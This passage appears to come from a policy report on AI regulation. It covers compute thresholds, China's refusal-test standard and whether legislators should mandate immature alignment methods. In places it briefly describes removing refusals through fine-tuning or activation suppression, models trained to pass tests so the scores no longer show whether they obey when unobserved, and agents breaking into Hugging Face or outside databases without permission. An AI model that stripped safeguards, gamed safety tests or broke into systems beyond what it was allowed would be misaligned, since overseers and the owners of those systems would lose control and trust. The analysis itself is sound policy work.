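Inspectors could test compliance with a shutdown duty through unannounced drills. They would ask the company to move a small share of traffic to an earlier model and time how long it took. They would then pick a few internal agents at random and ask the company to find and stop them. A company that took two days to locate an agent would fail, regardless of its written procedure.

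A developer could easily evade the wait by calling a project safety research, which the rule exempts, and then using the new model to develop methods that also make the next one more capable. Inspectors could sample the exempt projects and read their code, but they would need to know enough about AI research to tell safety work from work that improves capabilities.

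## Two AI rules that fixed a method early: compute thresholds and China's refusal tests

The pause that Sanders and Casar propose would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, the same threshold the EU's AI Act uses for the models it regulates most strictly. California's threshold is ten times higher. Both numbers date from 2023, when the amount of computing was a fairly good guide to what a model could do. That year, a Chinese standards committee also decided to judge chatbots partly by how often they refuse forbidden questions. These rules are now old enough to show how companies respond when a rule names a method, and whether officials change it.

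### How training compute became a legal test

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common way to estimate it is to multiply the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns) by the number of tokens of training text, then by six. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, cites the same figure from an Austrian regulator. This puts the model above the EU's compute threshold and below California's.

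A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, and nobody has to agree on a test of dangerous abilities first. A university or a small start-up can see immediately that the law doesn't cover it.

The 10²⁶ figure comes from President Biden's 2023 order requiring safety reports from AI developers. The order used it as a placeholder until the Commerce Department defined its own criteria, which the department was supposed to update regularly. CSIS describes the order's threshold as the reference point for most US state bills and a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who were writing their rules for general-purpose models at about the same time. President Trump has since revoked the order, but the placeholder is now in the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

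The EU's lower threshold covers many more models. In May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶ (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. A company whose model crosses the EU threshold must notify the European Commission, though it can argue that the model is safe enough to be exempt from the stricter duties. Publishing the model under an open licence doesn't exempt it.

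### GPT-5 and the smaller training run

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, it practises tasks and learns from feedback. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times more computing power for pre-training than for post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that researchers then found ways to make extra post-training far more useful, and estimates very roughly that this cut the pre-training needed for a given performance by a factor of ten.

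Suppose a model made in the old way took 2 × 10²⁶ operations of pre-training and 2 × 10²⁴ of post-training, putting it above both legal thresholds. A model made in the new way could match it with about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations in total, above the EU's threshold but far below California's.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, training a model that continued the trend of earlier GPT models would have taken about 10²⁷ operations. GPT-5 is not one of the three models that Epoch placed above 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI would still count as a frontier developer in California because of GPT-4.5, but the state's duties to assess models and report incidents mostly concern frontier models, and GPT-5 may not legally be one.

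Claude Mythos Preview, which could take over AISI's simulated company network, is not among the three either. It may be below the compute threshold, or Epoch may have had too little information to make an estimate, since developers rarely publish compute figures. Outsiders therefore can't always tell which models the Californian law covers.

Epoch AI expected the fall to be temporary. Companies were expanding post-training fast enough that it would soon take up much of their training budgets, so GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. But Epoch also noted that it is hard to say what counts as training compute. It is unclear, for example, whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote its practice material. California's SB 53 adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total, but its definition doesn't mention this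 case.

Even a well-chosen compute threshold would mainly cover the first models to gain an ability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that models small enough to run on a personal computer match the abilities of the best models in less than a year. Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that regulators most need to see the first models, because nobody yet knows what they can do.

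There is no good evidence that a developer has kept a training run small to avoid either threshold. Epoch attributes GPT-5's smaller training run to competition, a lack of time and the difficulty of scaling up the new methods. OpenAI also released the model before California's governor signed SB 53.

### Adding money to the test

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, in September 2024. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ compute threshold.

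| Law or bill | Compute line | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10²⁵ | None |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | 10²⁶, or 10²⁵ for a fine-tuned model | Computing worth $100 million, or $10 million for a fine-tuned model |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 (California, New York, Illinois) | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $50 million to be covered at all |
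| H.B. 4668 (Michigan, not close to passing) | None | More than $5 million of computing on the model, and $100 million on all models within 12 months |

Most of these money tests don't address Newsom's objection. They identify companies that can afford to comply, which is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. Adding a revenue test to a compute test can only reduce the number of companies covered. The June draft would have exempted a start-up that had raised billions and trained an enormous model but not yet sold anything. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws avoid this, because they use the revenue test only to decide which developers count as large and have extra duties.

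CSIS thinks the $5 million threshold in Michigan's bill was meant to cover cheaper models like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost about $6 million to train. But $5 million buys more computing each year, so models of the same ability would gradually fall below the threshold.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate rule for models made with one technique, distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Legislators probably included the rule because DeepSeek had just alarmed them with a distilled model. Developers could have avoided it by making a small, capable model in another way, and legislators removed it before the act became law.

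### Who can move the numbers

The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. They have three months to object and can extend this by three more. Including drafting and consultation, a change could take less than a year. The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to an individual model below the threshold without changing the threshold. CSIS still gave the threshold as 10²⁵ in June 2026, about two and a half years after negotiators agreed on it.

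California's compute threshold takes longer to change, because the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations have no effect until the legislature acts. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An earlier version of SB 53 would have had the attorney general report on smaller developers that might create a catastrophic risk. Covering those developers would still have required a new law, and legislators dropped the provision. New York's regulator can make rules under the RAISE Act. The federal draft would have had the director of CAISI recommend updated definitions every year from 2028.

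The EU's default compute threshold, with discretion to go below it, seems the best of these designs. A law could instead define frontier AI by ability, as a World Internet Conference report does, without a compute threshold. This is easy in a research report, but under such a law a developer might have to test its model to learn whether the law required testing.

The EU's compute threshold has helped the Commission start work without first having to prove that any model is dangerous. The Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines on 2 August 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). By the end of that month it had sent companies questions about safety and security, and in October it was reviewing answers from more than 30 of them, including Chinese ones, according to Arab 48's *قانون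 الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The questions don't imply that any company broke the law. Unless Epoch's list misses many models, the Commission probably also questioned companies other than the developers of the 18 or so models that Epoch places above 10²⁵.

### China's question banks

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, a regulation of August 2023, require a safety assessment before launch. They also require providers to register chatbots that could influence public opinion. The assessment's pass marks come from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, rather than from the regulation.

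TC260 had a draft by October 2023 that already included a refusal test and a bank of test questions (*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). It published the final technical document four months later (TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024)). China then turned the document into a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which was issued in April 2025 and has been in force since 1 November 2025.

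| What the test asks | Minimum size of the question bank | Questions sampled | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the model's answers avoid 31 listed risks? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 percent of answers contain none of them |
| Does it refuse what it should refuse? | 500 | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Does it answer what it should answer? | 500 | 300 | No more than 5 percent refused |

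The 31 risks range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to discrimination, copyright infringement and inaccuracy. The third test prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. The test questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the model has to discuss these subjects without saying anything forbidden.

Zhang and colleagues note that the national standard is only recommended. But a company must register before it can launch, and the standard says that it supports registration and testing, so a company that ignored it would have to satisfy officials in some other way. The 2024 document allowed a provider to use a different measure if it explained the choice and proved that the measure was equally effective.

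### How companies pass

The national standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model, then test it again. A company can therefore write the questions, train on them and mark the results, although it must update its question banks at least once a month. The 2024 document let companies assess themselves or hire an outside assessor. A self-assessment needed signatures from the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for its legal part.

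Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China was also testing models itself, checking their answers on political topics and on President Xi Jinping. Officials may also ask for far more than the written minimum. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal article reporting that companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the minimum in TC260's document. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

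Specialised agencies now coach companies for the assessment, according to another Wall Street Journal report relayed by Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*. Some companies that take the test, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, also helped draft the national standard for it, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

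### What a refusal score shows

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it many forbidden requests paired with polite refusals, then rewarding it for refusing similar ones. This is one of the oldest and most common alignment methods, and China's standard makes it compulsory in practice for public chatbots. The 90 percent test applies to the model's own output before any filtering, so adding a filter to a model that was not trained to refuse would not be enough.

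A model can pass the test without refusing any questions about one particular danger. The standard requires the bank of questions that a model must refuse to include at least 20 on each of 17 risks. If a bank of 500 has only 20 questions on terrorism, a model could answer all 20, refuse the other 480 and still pass with 96 percent. A regulator may accept a 4 percent failure rate for politically awkward remarks, but that rate would be far too high for instructions on making a pathogen, where one complete answer could be enough to make one.

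Refusals are also easy to remove. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and it then complied with most harmful requests. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that 13 open-weight chat models each represented refusal largely as a single pattern in their activations, and that suppressing this pattern made the models stop refusing harmful requests. A Chinese company's model can therefore pass the test, but once the company publishes the weights, it can't stop others from removing the refusals.

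A model can also change in ways that a refusal rate doesn't measure. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a model on text scripted by the Chinese state. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model said it was, but after retraining on 64,000 examples the model described China as democratic. The retrained model didn't refuse the question, so a count of refusals would have missed the change. The researchers couldn't retrain the leading American models, so they compared those models' answers in Chinese and English. Claude Sonnet's answer in Chinese was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its answer in English 68.8 percent of the time, though Anthropic doesn't train Claude to pass China's test.

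The test seems to produce what the Chinese government wants. *Chinese AI Models Refuse or Distort Political Questions* (2026) describes a study in which Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton put 145 sensitive political questions to four Chinese models and five Western ones. The Chinese models refused much more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. The comparison can't show that the rules caused the difference, because Chinese companies might have censored their models anyway and trained them on different text. But the gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests weaker technology doesn't explain all of it.

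### What TC260 changed, and what it left alone

TC260 and the two state agencies that issue national standards can change the test without a legislature's approval. The 2024 document became a national standard after 14 months, and the standard took effect about six months later. Over those 20 months, all the figures in the table above stayed the same, although models became far more capable.

The national standard loosened some of the 2024 document's rules. The 2024 document made the refusal percentages a requirement, while the standard moves them to an appendix of reference methods. Its main text requires only that models refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. The 2024 document also required companies to suspend users who entered forbidden content three times in a row or five times in a day, and the standard lets each company choose the number.

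Neither version tests for the dangers this report has mostly discussed. In 2024 TC260 told providers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but set no tests for these. The 31 risks in the national standard don't include them either. A refusal test would also not have predicted the Hugging Face attack, since no user had asked the agents to break in there.

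Still, the standard has brought some benefits. Companies have to test a chatbot before launch and again after important updates, and the staff who do this work could learn to run other tests. Zhang and colleagues see the numerical pass marks as a precedent that China could extend to more severe threats. In the introduction to its translation, CSET doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

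### How far two examples can go

Both rules took effect fairly quickly because they used something a company could count. Officials then mostly left the numbers alone, even where they could have changed them without a new law, so the power to revise a rule doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. It's unclear whether officials were slow or simply satisfied. The EU may see no need to change its compute threshold when it can add individual models, and China's regulators may want no more than a 95 percent refusal rate.

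Companies had more reason to train models to pass China's refusal test than to stay below the compute thresholds. A threshold only determines which developers a law covers, and a developer that trained a smaller model to stay below it might lose customers to rivals. China's test covers how the model behaves, and developers can pass it with a little extra training on similar questions. If legislators required an alignment method after an accident, companies would probably respond more as they have to China's test.

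Training models to pass a required test may be a bigger problem for rules about loss of control than it was in China. China's regulators wanted the refusals themselves, so a model trained to pass the test still gave them most of what they wanted. A government worried about loss of control would use the test score as evidence of something it can't observe directly, such as whether the model would obey when nobody was checking. Training the model to pass would make that evidence much less useful.

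Officials chose both methods in 2023, after ChatGPT had become popular but before any AI system had done serious harm on its own, so neither rule was a response to a disaster. Two rules are also too few to show how often early choices last, especially since they were chosen as examples partly because their numbers survived. Legislators sometimes remove a bad method before it becomes law, as New York's did with a clause on distilled models.

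## Immature rules or no rules: the argument

If an AI agent escapes its developer's control and people die, some legislators will want to require an alignment method by law, such as training models to refuse certain requests or scanning a model's internals before release. Others will object that these methods are immature, and that companies would have to keep using them long after researchers had found better ones. The objection depends on four claims: legislators act quickly after a disaster, they choose from the methods already available, their choice stays in force for a long time, and a bad choice either reassures people falsely or draws effort away from better methods.

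The best-developed version of this argument is about banks. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, the Yale law professor Roberta Romano argues that Congress passes major financial laws only in a crisis, when it knows little about what went wrong, and adopts ready-made solutions that often fit the problem poorly. Markets then change, and US checks and balances make the flawed law hard to revise. In *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2024), she calls the result a "regulatory ratchet", because Congress layers each new statute on top of the old ones. Scholars who share her view call such statutes "bubble laws", according to *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021).

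### Disasters don't reliably produce laws

Romano's pattern comes from tracing laws back to the crises behind them, so a crisis that led to no law can't count against it. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) started from disasters instead, in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. They studied 85 countries whose governments had rated their own progress on 22 activities that reduce disaster risk, and compared the number and severity of natural disasters in 2007–2011 with the change in those ratings by 2011–2015. Countries that had suffered more than usual generally improved no more than the others, and the correlation was very weak and slightly negative. Chile and Japan both had far more disaster deaths than their long-run averages, but Chile reported one of the largest improvements and Japan almost none.

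Governments may rate themselves generously. An AI disaster might also move legislators more than a flood does, because there could be a company to blame. But Congress's record after the Hugging Face breach looks similar, as it had passed no binding law after 136 days. If legislators often fail to act after a disaster, they are less likely to rush a bad method into law, but also less likely to pass a good one, which strengthens the case for acting early.

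### What legislators have at hand

The claim that legislators turn to existing proposals is well supported, since the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act had drafted their main provisions before the breach. But most existing proposals are not alignment methods. CSIS sees signs of a consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and the other leading proposals cover incident reports, audits, government tests and off switches. The published texts and summaries of the leading federal bills don't name any alignment technique that developers must use.

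An immature method could still enter the law indirectly, when a statute states a general duty and someone else has to decide what satisfies it. OpenAI's June blueprint, for example, would have developers evaluate their models for misalignment and loss of control, which, as Khan noted, has no agreed measure. A regulator enforcing that duty would probably accept whatever the largest companies were already doing. Similarly, if Congress later made the White House accord binding, it could end up adopting the alignment-monitoring standards that the companies are due to write for themselves by the end of January.

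### Which choices last

Compute thresholds and China's refusal tests both kept their original numbers for years while models changed greatly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, draws on older cases. The internet's designers wrote its early protocols for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of those machines within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the internet's weaknesses remained as it became a commercial network.

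The internet's insecure technology became entrenched because no rule had required anything better, so the internet is a better argument for early rules than against them. Tobacco is a closer example of a weak law that lasted. The first US regulation, in 1966, required one line on each packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for that line in place of stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota.

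Other laws have changed quickly. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). California amended its content-labelling law twice before most companies had to comply.

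These cases suggest that a rule lasts longest when Congress wrote it and the regulated companies don't object to it. Federal laws can take years to update even when most people agree on the change, according to ARI, while state legislatures such as California's pass hundreds of bills a year. A company that objects to a rule will press for its repeal, as xAI did in Colorado. Companies would have much less reason to object to an alignment test that was easy to pass but useless.

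### False assurance and lost effort

False assurance means people take more risk because a measure makes them feel safe. A regulator might let a company release a model because the model passed a scan that misses most hidden goals. Courts might also treat compliance as a defence. In 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal law on cigarette labels blocked some lawsuits claiming that cigarette advertising should have carried stronger warnings.

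Most of this danger comes from the certificate. If a law only required developers to scan a model and report the result, a clean result might still reassure some people, but no official would have approved the model because of it.

The claim about lost effort is harder to test, because nobody seems to have measured how much safety research a mandate displaces. But a law passed in early 2025 might have required developers to use sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that several teams have since found disappointing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind could now be assigning scarce researchers to produce scans the researchers no longer trust.

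### What happens when nothing is ready

People who want to legislate early predict that an unprepared government will respond to a major AI incident with symbolic gestures, voluntary promises or a crude halt, and will then lose the chance to pass a law.

The prediction about voluntary promises came true in September with the White House accord. But the House already had a finished bill by then, so a shortage of drafts doesn't explain the accord. Similarly, a Utah House committee approved a frontier AI bill without dissent earlier in the year, but the White House called it "unfixable" and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

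The evidence for the crude halt is stronger, because the Commerce Department improvised one against Anthropic in June over a narrow jailbreak finding. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expects officials to keep handling such cases one at a time unless Congress acts. If an AI incident killed people, officials improvising with the same powers would probably go much further.

It is less clear that the chance to legislate disappears. Bommasani and colleagues warn that policy windows close, but new incidents and the midterm elections kept the 2026 window open, and the bills circulating in December were stronger than those in July. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues, but overriding a veto takes 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if every member votes. At a panel on 1 December, neither the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia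 nor the privacy advocate Alan Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year (Keith).

Governments that wait also lose time that a later law can't recover. Bullock argues that the government needs years to build the expertise to regulate AI, so it should start before it knows which rules it will need. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that rapidly improve their successors. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, so they would come too late if governments waited for the systems to exist before starting.

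Companies may not slow down unless a law makes them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts all the competitors equally. If an accident convinces them that a disaster would be worse, that doesn't change who gains by going first. If each company also thinks its own system is likelier to turn out safe than its rival's, the accident speeds up the race. The model predicts a change only if governments make whoever causes the harm pay for it, or otherwise change what the winner gains. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model by at least six weeks is some evidence against this prediction, though six weeks is a small part of the race.

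### The evidence dilemma

Bommasani and colleagues take the term "evidence dilemma" from an international report by 96 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The dilemma is that measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or make it impossible to reduce the harm if AI abilities improve suddenly.

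The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, describes the downside of acting early differently, warning that a premature response "risks entrenching ineffective policies". If governments could easily replace a bad rule, acting early would at worst waste some money and effort, which would be worth accepting to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The case for waiting therefore becomes stronger as rules become harder to replace.

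In response, both reports recommend rules that produce evidence. Bommasani and colleagues add that legislators needn't wait for harm to occur, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode.

The evidence about the risks has improved since 2025, when Bommasani and colleagues listed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as risks with unclear but growing evidence. By the time of the Carnegie report, models had found unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. Waiting for more proof that models can hack would now be hard to justify. For alignment methods, though, the missing evidence is mostly about whether they work, and planted-flaw drills would provide more of it than incident reports, which won't provide much.

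### A worked example

The example below uses invented numbers to show how the speed of replacement and the chance of getting no law interact. Suppose AI would cause the same expected harm every year for 10 years. A legislature can now require an immature alignment method that prevents 30 percent of the harm, and a mature method that prevents 80 percent will be available after 2 years. Preventing all of one year's harm counts as 1 unit.

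| What the legislature does | Calculation | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Requires the immature method and keeps it for 8 years | 8 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Waits 2 years and requires the mature method | 2 × 0 + 8 × 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Requires the immature method and replaces it after 2 years | 2 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.8 | 7.0 |

If the legislature keeps the immature method for T years, where T is at least 2, the total is 0.3T + 0.8(10 − T), or 8 − 0.5T. This is more than 6.4, the total from waiting, only if T is less than 3.2. Acting early is therefore better than waiting only if the legislature replaces the immature method less than 1.2 years after the mature one appears.

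So far the example assumes that a legislature that waits will certainly pass the better law. If the probability that it never does is p, waiting is worth 6.4 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than 4.0 when p exceeds 0.375. Above that threshold, even an immature rule that lasts 8 years is better than waiting.

For Congress, 37.5 percent doesn't seem high, given its record in 2026, though Congress is also the legislature most likely to leave a bad rule in place for 8 years. California's legislature is more likely to pass a law later, but also more likely to replace an early one quickly. The example therefore gives some support to acting early in both places, for different reasons.

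The numbers leave out a lot, and some of the omissions favour waiting:

- The risk may grow. If the harm in each year were proportional to the number of the year, so that year 10 was ten times as bad as year 1, the legislature would have to replace the method within about 2.6 years. The 37.5 percent figure would happen to stay the same.
- The early rule may delay the mature method by drawing researchers away. If the method arrived after 4 years because of the rule, and the legislature adopted it immediately, the total would be 6.0, which is worse than waiting.
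- False assurance may cancel part of the benefit. If the immature method really prevented only 10 percent of the harm, keeping it for 8 years would be worth 2.4 units, and the chance of no later law would have to exceed 62.5 percent.

Other factors that the example omits favour acting early. The mature method may arrive much later than expected or never, and inspectors may learn from enforcing a poor rule how to enforce a better one. The example also ignores the cost of compliance and credits the law with preventing harm that companies might have prevented voluntarily. It treats all harm as something that can be added up and averaged, which is a poor way to account for an irreversible disaster.

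### Writing a rule that is easier to replace

A statute can require an outcome and leave the method to the developer. For example, it could prohibit a developer's agents from entering another organisation's computers without permission, and developers could then change their containment methods without waiting for Congress. This works well when a violation leaves traces that an inspector can find, but badly for alignment, because nobody can yet check whether a model would obey in an emergency until one occurs. Broader outcome standards can also be vague. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited releasing models that posed "unreasonable" catastrophic risks, which would have left courts to decide how much risk was reasonable.

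The statute could also set the duty and have an agency write the details by a deadline. ARI wants any federal law to let an agency change which developers the law covers and which incidents they must report. This would take longer and depend on officials who may not care about AI safety. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would write many of the rules, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Khan adds that an agency free to revise its own standards is always open to influence from the companies that know most about the technology. Agencies usually guard against this by publishing a draft, taking public comments and giving reasons for their decisions, which makes revision slower.

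Congress can press an agency to meet a deadline by setting a strict rule that takes effect if the agency misses it. In 1984 it ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to write treatment standards for hazardous waste, and said companies could no longer bury untreated waste if the agency missed its deadlines. Both the agency and the companies then had a reason to want the rules finished, and the agency completed the main set by the last deadline in 1990. An AI law could similarly apply a strict temporary rule until the agency replaced it, but if the agency never did, the strict rule would stay in force.

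The EU's AI Act requires model evaluations to follow the "state of the art", so the requirement can change as researchers improve the methods, without anyone amending the law. But somebody has to decide what the state of the art is, and only a few companies know. The requirement can also be very weak when the best available method is poor, as it is for alignment. Illinois's audit law has a similar clause on "best practices". Bullock expects auditors competing for clients to weaken those practices unless a regulator sets a minimum.

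Romano's own remedy is for crisis laws to expire after five or six years, with criteria for reviewing them in the original statute, according to The Regulatory Review. Romano and Levin, in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*, recommend expiry dates because crisis laws are hard to change while innovation continues in the markets they regulate. For alignment methods, five or six years may be too long. In the worked example, replacing the immature method after five years gives 5.5 units, and replacing it after six gives 5.0. Waiting gives more than either, unless the chance that no law is passed later is above roughly 14 percent in the five-year case or 22 percent in the six-year case. An expiry date of two or three years would fit better.

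The drawback of an expiry date is that a useful law can lapse if Congress does nothing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about attacks, lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025 because Congress hadn't renewed it. Legislators could reduce this risk by setting an expiry date only for the specific method the law names. The developer's general duty to control its models would continue, and the regulator would have to approve a new method or explain why none was good enough.

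Finally, a legislature can require disclosure before it requires any safety method. A disclosure rule commits companies to very little, so less can become entrenched. But disclosure alone doesn't make anyone safer. ARI notes that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found in a model already in use. Companies can also comply with very little effort. Bullock cites xAI's framework, which gives only a cursory description of the company's practices. Bommasani and colleagues want independent checks as well, because tobacco companies knew from their own research that smoking was harmful and spent decades telling the public that the science was uncertain.

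### When a federal rule overrides the states

A weak federal rule does more damage if it also stops the states from passing stronger ones. Normally a state can experiment while Congress delays, and other legislatures can copy what works, but preemption prevents this. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of tobacco, where weaker federal regulation overrode more assertive state efforts.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act includes a three-year preemption of state laws. Bullock expects courts to apply it to any state law that in practice forces developers to change how they build models, even if the law is written to regulate only how models are used. He thinks it would cover a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, as well as the state laws on catastrophic risk. He worries more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028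 and 2029, when the risks will probably be greater. He thinks the draft could lock in a framework that was good for 2026 but inadequate later.

In the worked example, three years is almost exactly the longest freeze the legislature could accept before waiting became the better choice. If a state replaced an immature federal method on the day the freeze ended, the total would be 6.5 units, slightly better than waiting. If the state's rule took three more months to bind, as California's did, the total would be just under 6.4, slightly worse than waiting. The numbers are invented, so they can't settle a choice this close, but they do show that a freeze would leave little room for delay.

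Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before federal standards exist, developers could go years without either. The federal law could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the federal duty that replaces it has taken effect.

The revised FRONTIER Act would make a weak federal rule much less harmful because it would leave stronger state laws in place. But someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective" than the federal one. If a state required an alignment scan that Congress had rejected as misleading, the state might call its law stronger, while the developer might call it worse. The bill could give that decision to a court or an agency, but either would need some expertise in alignment.

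### The objection that any early mandate harms innovation

Some people think governments should not impose any AI rules until the harm is clear, because companies must pay to comply immediately while the benefit is uncertain. Engineers who must meet an old requirement may avoid a safer design that doesn't fit it, and compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues that conflicting state laws could make some small firms withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult.

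His group also estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the cost of duties that apply to a handful of frontier developers. The industry's strongest argument is probably its warning about fixed methods, which applies far more to an alignment mandate than to a duty to report a break-in.

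People who dislike hasty laws can still support mandates. In a February 2026 column for RealClearWorld, Joe Buccino, a retired US Army colonel, argues that panic about AI prevents sensible policy, but he wants mandatory testing for high-risk systems that federal agencies buy, along with outside audits. He also claims that AI has no agency and that its risks come from misuse, inadequate testing and bad incentives. That claim is harder to accept since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face five months later with no human directing them.

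### The objection that only a ban would be enough

Supporters of a ban, such as the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, can reject the choice between immature and mature methods because both leave some risk of human extinction. Suppose that advanced AI carried a 2 percent chance of extinction each year. Over 10 years without any alignment method, the chance would be about 18 percent. With the best sequence in the worked example, in which a mature method replaces an immature one after 2 years, it would still be about 6 percent. Someone who believes the annual risk is near 2 percent can reasonably find that unacceptable, however well Congress drafts the law. If they thought the risk was a thousandth of that, they would care much more about the benefits lost by banning a useful technology. Much of this dispute is therefore about the size of the risk, which the evidence doesn't settle.

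Even a ban would need preparation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists questions that researchers should answer before an emergency, including how the world would shut down a highly capable AI that had copied itself out of its developer's control, and what turns a warning shot into useful change. A government enforcing a ban would also need inspectors, company records and secure model weights, which weaker laws could help provide.

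Illinois passed its audit requirement eight months after California settled for disclosure, which suggests that, so far, modest laws haven't made state legislators less willing to act. Ban supporters may still worry that a modest law would do so, and they would have much more reason to if a federal law stopped states from going further.
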